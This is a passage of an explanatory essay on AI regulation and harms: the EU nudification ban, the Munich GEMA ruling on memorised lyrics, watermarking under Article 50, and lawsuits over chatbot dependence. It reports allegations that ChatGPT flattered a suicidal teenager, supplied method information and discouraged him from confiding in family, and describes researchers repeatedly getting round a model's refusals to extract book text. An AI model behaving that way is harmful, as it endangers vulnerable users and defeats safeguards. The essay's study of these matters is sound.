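The scandal helped to produce the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two prohibitions to the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

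The ban applies to "providers", the companies that put a system on the market. They may not sell a system intended for such material, or a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards against it when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The regulation's preamble lists safeguards that could count, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection, which are much the same layers that failed at xAI. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

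The Act defines "deployers" as those who use an AI system in their work. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts private individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal ends. The criminal law, rather than these duties, therefore applies to a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph.

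The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts from the ban. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if she objects, and it probably wouldn't cover many of the images that CCDH counted. X's own rule of January 2026 is stricter than the new law on this point. The exclusion protects swimwear shops and try-on apps, but it also leaves out much of what caused the scandal.

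Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not enforced the rules it already had. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *Targeted and Ignored*: the strongest existing duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 such websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on the sites, while 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. The regulation calls only for reasonable corrective measures after misuse, and a developer can do little about a copy on someone else's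 computer. Labelling generated images wouldn't help the victims much either, since a fake nude humiliates the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake.

Enforcement has barely begun. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found nine of the biggest nudification sites still online that day. A site may lawfully stay open if it reliably collects and proves the consent of everyone it depicts, but Mantzarlis could not verify what safeguards the nine had.

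## Memorised song lyrics and the requirement not to leak training data

A generative model can do harm by reproducing material it memorised during training, such as a stranger's phone number or the words of a song. Gu's list covers both cases in one requirement, while NIST's treats privacy and intellectual property separately.

### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine songs, including the party hit "Atemlos" and a children's song about Christmas baking. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as how the chorus of a song went, and received recognisable lyrics. ChatGPT had not searched the web, so the lyrics came from the models behind it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

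Munich's regional court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from all their training text and store none of it. It called the reproduction of training text a "rare bug", and said GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by retrying their prompts and by setting up custom versions of the chatbot as experts on lyrics.

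The answers were often only partly right. For the song "36 Grad", ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up the first verse.

### Why a model stores some passages

Memorisation follows from the training penalty described at the start. Suppose a chorus has 25 tokens, and a model that knows German but has never seen the song gives each correct token a probability of 0.2. The penalty for the chorus is then 25 × 1.61, or about 40. If the model stores the chorus and gives each token a probability of 0.99, the penalty falls to about 0.25. This reduction hardly matters for a text that occurs once among billions. But if the chorus appears on a thousand websites, training moves the weights in the same direction a thousand times, and the total reduction is about 40,000.

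Distinctive wording also makes memorisation more likely. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general rules of language, so it gains little by memorising the sentence. Those rules don't predict a songwriter's unusual image, so the model can predict that line well only by memorising it. LG München I adds that memorisation occurs mostly in large models, which have more weights to store text in.

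The model invented the court cases, by contrast, when the text it needed occurred in the training data once or not at all. ChatGPT got the chorus of "36 Grad" right and the verse wrong, perhaps also because the chorus is repeated more often.

To tell copying from chance, researchers who have the training data can compare it with the output. Length settles the matter quickly. At a probability of 0.2 per token, a model that had never seen the song would produce all 25 tokens of the chorus about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Few developers disclose their training data, so outsiders often have to measure how sure the model is instead. A common measure is perplexity:

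perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The model that was not trained on the chorus has a perplexity of 5 on it, while the model that memorised it has a perplexity of 1.01. A low perplexity proves memorisation only if the passage is also long and unusual, because any model can predict the end of a common proverb with high confidence.

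In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation across whole books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Anyone can download the models they tested and read off these probabilities. To have an even chance of getting all 50 tokens right, a model must give each one a probability of about 98.6% on average.

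Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had at least an even chance of reproducing passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For an earlier Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, Llama 3.1 70B's figure was 0.13%. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books. Fame seems to explain the difference between the two novels, which would make sense if repetition is the main cause of memorisation, since people quote Harry Potter all over the web.

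### What the Munich court decided

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with technical help. LG München I held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the recorded sound but is still a copy, and to a type of image file that scatters a picture's information throughout the file. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a separate piece of the model that held the lyrics. The court said the law doesn't require a separate piece, and that the court didn't need to know exactly how memorisation works. The lyrics were also perceptible, since anyone could get them by asking the models for them.

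OpenAI relied on an exception in European law for text and data mining, which means analysing works automatically to find patterns, trends and correlations. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while collecting and preparing training data. But GEMA had complained only about the copies in the model, as Förster (2026), a German law professor, points out. The court held that the exception does not cover those copies, because storing lyrics in a model serves no further analysis.

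The court added that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if developers cannot prevent memorisation. OpenAI had told the court that it could not completely stop its models from generating training text. Together, the two statements suggest that a developer in Germany needs a licence for most of the copyrighted text it trains on. Higher courts may well narrow this.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and GEMA had only asked simple questions. It accepted that a user who provokes an output might be responsible instead. OpenAI had shown how this could happen with a riddle of 13 small questions whose one-word answers together formed fragments of two of the songs, but GEMA's questions were nothing like those.

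OpenAI knew by 2021 that its models could memorise training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) reported over 600 passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised word for word. OpenAI confirmed that the passages matched its training data, and one of the study's co-authors worked there.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has not yet set. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court rejected GEMA's separate claim that crediting altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

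A guest post on a copyright blog, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court inferred a copy in the model from fragments as small as a 25-word chorus. The odds calculated above make this objection weak for the chorus, but it is stronger against the court's statement that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely. For four of the nine songs, the court relied on matches with only part of the text, and ChatGPT's invented verse of "36 Grad" is hardly evidence that the model contained the real one. A finding of partial copying would probably have led to the same outcome, since the order covers copying in whole or in part.

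OpenAI appealed, and the case is pending at Munich's higher regional court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a law firm's case tracker. OpenAI had told the lower court to expect about 18 months until an appeal hearing, which would mean spring 2027. The lower court has since ruled against Suno, which makes a music generator. The court's July 2026 order, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to copy the songs to train a model, even in the United States. That ruling is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

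### Why an English court saw no copy

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Little of the case remained by then. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not link the training to the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about the generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

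Getty was left arguing that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge found evidence that Stability had used Getty's pictures in training, and agreed that letting people in Britain download the weights counted as importing them. The claim still failed because the judge held that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The judge described the weights as the product of patterns learnt during training.

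The two rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. GEMA had nine song lyrics and transcripts of ChatGPT reciting them. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in Britain (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). That argument doesn't depend on whether the model can reproduce any particular photograph. Both courts could be right about the facts before them, because a language model could contain "Atemlos" while an image model contained none of Getty's photographs.

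The two courts do differ on the principle. The English judge treated learning patterns as an alternative to storing copies, whereas LG München I said that it makes no difference which term is used if the text can be reproduced. The Munich view is more convincing. A pattern detailed enough to reproduce a song is a copy of it, and the songwriter loses the same royalties whatever engineers call it. But this view also means testing each work separately to see whether the model contains a copy, and on Cooper and colleagues' figures most authors would find little of their books in the model.

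The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The European Union's highest court may address the problem before Germany's courts do. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright in news articles.

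### Privacy and copyright are different interests

Millions of Germans know the words to "Atemlos". The songwriter complains that OpenAI used the lyrics without permission or payment. Copyright protects the song's wording but not its subject, so a model may describe what the song is about.

In an example from Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 also reproduced one person's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Copyright does not protect a phone number, but strangers can use these details to find the person, and that harm is the same if the model puts the information in its own words. Sometimes just revealing that someone's record was in the training data is harmful, for example if the data came from an addiction clinic.

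Famous works are most at risk because they appear so often in the training data. The most sensitive private facts tend to be rare, but rarity protects them only partially. Carlini and colleagues extracted several passages that each occurred in just one document.

### Duplicates, filters, unlearning and licences

Since repetition is the main cause of memorisation, the obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. GEMA told the court that OpenAI could have trained on properly deduplicated data. Deduplicating a hit song is difficult because its lyrics appear in different layouts, with and without guitar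 chords, and a few lines at a time in reviews. A chorus also repeats within the song.

An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks close matches. It's cheap, and in London blocking some prompts was enough to end part of Getty's case. In Munich a filter would solve the problem only for outputs. The copy in the weights would remain, and the court said that a copy counts even if only someone with full access to the weights could extract it. Filters work poorly for privacy because the developer would need a list of everyone's private information.

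Safeguards also vary widely between developers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of it nearly word for word, although the researchers did nothing to defeat its safeguards. They had to try repeatedly to get round GPT-4.1's refusals, and it reproduced only 4% of the book before refusing to continue.

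Unlearning means making a trained model forget a particular text. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to do this. A developer can train the model further to make it unlikely to output the text, but the same weights also store much that the developer wants to keep, and a different prompt may still produce the text. The reliable method is to train a new model without the text, which OpenAI said takes six months. The court refused OpenAI a six-month grace period, noting that it had known of GEMA's complaint for a year.

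A licence makes the copying lawful without changing the model. LG München I noted that OpenAI could avoid the ban by buying one. For famous songs this is probably the best solution, since users do ask for lyrics and a society like GEMA can negotiate for thousands of writers at once. Letting owners opt out works less well. OpenAI said it respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can tell data-collecting programs to stay away. GEMA replied that such a file can block a whole directory but can't identify a single song, and lyrics often sit on sites that the songwriter doesn't control. Licences don't protect privacy, because a newspaper can sell the right to train on its archive without the consent of the people whose addresses appear in it.

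### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record in the training data can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are the same except for one record, M a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

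P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that a model trained without a certain patient's letter would have a 1% chance of revealing a certain diagnosis. If the developer includes the letter, the chance can rise to at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the letter would make no difference. The term δ adds a small allowance to the limit, so δ = 0.001 would raise it from 2.7% to about 2.8%.

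A developer can limit how much each record changes the weights at each training step and then add random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a given record was in the training data.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears in several records. With five copies of the letter, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the 1% chance could rise to more than 99%. Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that occurs once but gives almost no protection to a song on a thousand websites. Removing duplicates has roughly the opposite strengths, so a developer who wants to protect both may need both methods.

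### What privacy costs the other requirements

The noise that hides one person's record also hides some of what the model should learn. Stanford HAI describes two studies that measured this loss. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face images and found no method that improved everything they measured. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four sets but made the classifiers less fair, less explainable and less accurate, with accuracy falling by up to 33 percentage points. Training adjustments meant to improve fairness worked only on the most unbalanced set, and they reduced explainability and robustness.

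Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied a method that lets several institutions train one model together without sharing their records. When they added stronger privacy protection to a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, its accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with little data fared worst, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%, because they had too few records to outweigh the noise that the protection adds. Differential privacy can make a model less fair for the same reason, since minority groups also tend to have fewer records. Two methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

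Neither study tested a current generative model. One used face classifiers and the other used shared training on data such as brain scans and credit card records, so nobody should expect a chatbot to lose 33 or 14.8 points. Stanford HAI also cites a comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 was the most accurate and Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic output. These different strengths are weaker evidence of a conflict, because the researchers didn't change one property of a model and measure the effect on another.

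The two experiments still help to decide where differential privacy is worth using. When a hospital adapts a model to its patients' letters, the records mostly occur once and could do serious damage if they leaked. The hospital therefore has good reason to accept some loss of accuracy, provided it checks who is affected. A developer training on the public web will usually prevent more copying by removing duplicates than by using differential privacy, and should pay for the famous works that its model will memorise anyway.

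## Europe's labelling rule and the requirement that generated content be identifiable

The last requirement on Gu's list is that generated content be identifiable, because a generated picture that copies nobody's work and insults nobody can still mislead people who take it for a photograph. The European Union made much of this a legal duty in August 2026 through Article 50 of the AI Act.

### What people lose when they cannot tell

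In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the company's chief financial officer about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call where the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic AI imitation. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) before checking with head office.

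The trick worked because people treat a familiar face and voice as proof of identity. The European Commission lists fraud and impersonation among the risks that justify Article 50, along with misinformation and the deception of consumers. Courts and newspapers also rely on recordings as evidence. Convincing fakes weaken even genuine recordings as evidence, because a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is generated. Photographers and illustrators lose credit, and probably sales, if buyers can't distinguish their work from a model's.

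Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says in a statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice* (2026) that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. That right is broader than the law itself and would apply even to a harmless and accurate article.

### What Article 50 requires

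Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties. OpenAI is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a video with OpenAI's tools is a deployer. The table summarises the main duties in the European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | When this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
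| Providers | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter what the user put in | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers | Disclose deepfakes | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers | Disclose generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

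The rule also has exceptions for law enforcement. The later date for existing systems comes from the same European Union regulation that banned nudification apps. According to its preamble, providers of those systems needed four more months to adapt. The extra time applied only to marking outputs and has now run out.

A change counts as standard editing if it does not alter meaning or style. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty covers summaries, translations and face swaps but not spellchecking, minor cropping or red-eye removal. The duty also does not cover source code, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

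The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented eyewitness can count as a deepfake. Deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

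One of the two large exceptions lets a newspaper publish an article written entirely by a model without telling its readers, provided that someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. This is defensible if the aim is to prevent false reports, since a responsible editor does more for accuracy than a label does, but it is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's right to know.

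The other exception covers personal use, even when people share their deepfakes on social media. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the draft guidelines might still have required a label when such a deepfake concerned a matter of public interest. The Commission's published answers do not include that qualification. Under those answers, regular activity for profit counts as professional, so someone in Europe who regularly uses deepfakes to commit fraud for profit may be breaking the law by failing to label them.

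National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't specify how to make them. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It gives the details in two sections, one for providers and one for deployers.

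The code asks providers to add signed metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures, sound, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so the code asks only for a watermark. It exempts text under 200 tokens. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. Because text detection is less reliable, they may limit it to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, so a student whose teacher suspects cheating may be unable to run the test.

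Deployers who sign agree to show a European "AI" icon or an equivalent label. In a video, the label must appear at the beginning and again at regular intervals.

The European Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, and by 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section has 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the image company Midjourney are not on the list. Article 50 still binds them, but they have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that such companies may get more requests for information. An authority can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

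Garina points out that there are no common benchmarks for marks and detectors, so for now each company tests its own. This is also a weakness in the code, and its signatories can't fix it alone.

One argument for a legal rule is that a company may lose customers if it marks its output and its competitors don't. OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use it less, according to Search Engine Journal. A rule that covers every provider removes most of that disadvantage.

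### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the time a camera took a photograph. To sign the metadata, the provider's software computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and encodes that fingerprint with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone alters the picture or the metadata about its origin.

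The main standard, C2PA, also works for genuine photographs, because cameras and editing programs can sign what they produce. A signed file can therefore support a photographer's claim to a picture as well as identify a generated one. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. But the signature only makes changes to the signed file detectable, and anyone can take a screenshot, which produces a new file with no signature.

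A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The software changes many pixel values slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. Since the pattern extends across the picture, it can survive some cropping and compression. Someone can still weaken it, for instance by having another model redraw the image. Google's watermark is called SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies Google works with on such tools.

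Shared tools matter because a fact-checker with a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's model made it. IPTC says fact-checkers currently have to upload the picture to each provider's system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a way to direct such queries to the right detector.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to affect the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple method in 2023. Before each word, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into two random-looking halves. It then slightly raises the probability of every word in one half. (The method really works on tokens, but words make the example easier to follow.)

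A person who doesn't know the key will pick favoured words about half the time. Someone who has the key can repeat the splits, count the favoured words g among a total of T, and compute

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Here T/2 is the number of favoured words that chance would produce on average, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation, the typical size of a departure from that average. If 140 of 200 words are favoured, then

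z = (140 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a count this high in about one in 130 million human texts of the same length.

The same share of favoured words is much weaker evidence in a short text. If 14 of 20 words are favoured, z is only 1.8, and about one human text in 17 would score at least as high. For a fixed share, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling z requires a text four times as long.

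Rewriting also weakens the mark. If someone replaces 100 consecutive words of the 200-word text, about 50 of the new words will be favoured by chance. The total falls to about 120 and z to 2.8. Scattered changes weaken the mark more, because the favoured half depends on the preceding word. If a rewriter replaces a random half of the words, only about a quarter of the positions keep both their original word and the one before it. The expected count falls to about 110 and z to 1.4. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that another model without a watermark could do the rewriting, though so many changes might make the text worse.

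Anthropic uses a different method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the random draw for the next word often decides between equally good options, such as "overcast" or "grey" for the weather. The watermark replaces the random number behind that draw with one computed from the key and the preceding few words. Either word remains as likely as before, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the computed numbers.

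The complaint that watermarks degrade writing applies mainly to the simple method, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often. A method that changes only the source of the randomness doesn't need to do this. When Google DeepMind used its watermark on some of Gemini's traffic, it found no significant difference in users' ratings. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

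Both methods work badly when few next words are suitable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so that word carries no information about the key. In a factual text where the simple method raises the share of favoured words only to 55%, 200 words give a z of only 1.4. The code's threshold is therefore a minimum length for applying a watermark, and some longer texts will still have watermarks too weak to detect.

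### Detectors and false accusations

Companies such as Pangram sell detectors that don't need a key. They look for stylistic features that are more common in generated text, such as certain words and sentence patterns. Similar tools for pictures look for statistical traces of the generating process. Both kinds of tool can work on content from any model, including one that adds no mark, but people can write in a style similar to a model's, and models keep changing. Garina reports that the code doesn't yet treat this kind of detection as reliable enough.

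If a university runs 10,000 honest essays through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector will flag 100 of them. If students also hand in 100 generated essays and the detector catches 90, more than half of the 190 flagged essays are honest. If they hand in 1,000 generated essays and it catches 900, one in ten flagged essays is honest. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so a teacher can't work out from its error rate alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated.

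A watermark test can produce far fewer false alarms. With a threshold of z = 4, the simple method would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000, so it would probably flag none of the 10,000 human-written essays.

But a correct detection may still lead to a false accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices that use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. It accepts that a translation carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word, and that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A student who wrote an essay in Turkish and had Claude translate it would be flagged, even though every argument was the student's own. Universities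 should therefore ask for drafts after a positive result, and never find a student guilty on that result alone.

### Whether platforms show the labels

Most people will never run a detection tool, so they depend on the social network or website where they see a picture to read its mark and display a label. Meta has worked on labelling AI content on its platforms since February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), but tests of large platforms in 2025 had poor results. The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its signed metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 pieces of generated content across several platforms, which labelled about 30% of them.

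Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so the results may have improved since. But the law gives platforms little reason to hurry. Garina explains that a company that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to label anything. The Digital Services Act puts separate duties on the largest platforms. If providers marked 95% of generated pictures and platforms displayed labels for 30% of those, viewers would see a label on 28.5% of generated pictures.

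Platforms and the people who post on them also have a commercial reason to leave labels off. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

### Open models and unmarked fakes

The software that adds a text watermark is usually separate from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without that software. A fraudster has good reason to do so. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video evidence, listed open-weight models among four areas where it wanted the code to be stronger. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two major Chinese developers of open models, appears among its signatories.

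Defenders of marking can reply that most people use the big companies' products unmodified, and that a mark is useful if it exposes careless or casual deception. I think that's right, but it means Article 50 does least about the crime that best illustrates the need for it. A rule requiring a call back to a known phone number for large transfers would have protected Arup's employee better.

Stripped metadata is easier to deal with because the watermark provides a second layer. Signatories also agree not to remove existing marks from content that users feed into their systems, and they must forbid users to remove them. A ban in the terms of service won't stop users from taking screenshots, however, which lose the metadata. More detailed metadata would also create a privacy problem, since a file that records who made it could endanger someone filming police violence. WITNESS objected that the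 draft code's rules on signed metadata did not address privacy, and that companies disagree about which details in it count as personal data.

The most serious objection is that labels may make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Viewers who are used to seeing an "AI" icon on generated pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. Labelling more generated pictures makes this worse in one respect. As unmarked fakes become rarer, viewers have more reason to trust an unmarked picture, but the fakes that remain will come disproportionately from people who removed the mark on purpose.

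Part of the remedy is to word detection results carefully. Anthropic states that its test can't confirm that a person wrote a text or rule out that another company's model did, so a detector should report "no mark found" rather than "human-made". The other part is to have cameras sign genuine recordings as they make them, so that a newspaper or court has positive evidence of where a picture came from. This will take years because most existing cameras and all old photographs lack such signatures, and many honest people will have good reasons not to sign what they film.

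## The Raine and Character.AI lawsuits and the harm of emotional dependence

An AI label does little for people who already know they are talking to a machine. Most people who grow attached to a chatbot know this, and some rely on it for comfort so heavily that they may withdraw from friends and family. Since 2024, parents in the United States have taken this problem to court by suing OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose app lets users chat with invented characters.

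### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Their *First Amended Complaint* sets out the family's account, which has not been proven.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness, and later he wrote about suicide. According to the complaint, ChatGPT validated whatever he wrote, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see. The family says his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

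The legal claims are mostly about design. The complaint blames ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its humanlike expressions of empathy, its flattery, its replies that invite another message, and its constant availability. It also blames two changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, which Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule to refuse any discussion of self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care".

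The complaint understates the case for the first change. A flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, which is a serious kind of over-refusal. But a model that stays in the conversation must at some point stop acting as a confidant and press the user to contact someone who can help.

### OpenAI's answer and the other suits

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without needed context.

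Both sides could be describing the same transcripts accurately. Across thousands of chats, ChatGPT could have made a hundred referrals and also given many other replies that deepened Adam's reliance on it. The rise in his use also fits both accounts, because the chats could have worsened his distress or his distress could have led him to chat more. A jury would have to decide what would have happened without ChatGPT, which can't be determined from the transcripts alone.

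In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs also accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and they cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that it set out to make users dependent.

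### Character.AI's settlement, bankruptcy and sale

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the suit, he had formed a romantic relationship with one of the app's characters before his death. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a second suit, filed in Texas that December. That suit alleges that a chatbot told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online.

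In May 2025 the judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Character.AI had argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred them, but the judge was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output counts as speech. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, because at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. No trial followed. The technology site AI Productivity reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the suits over teenagers' mental health, and notes that a settlement sets no precedent.

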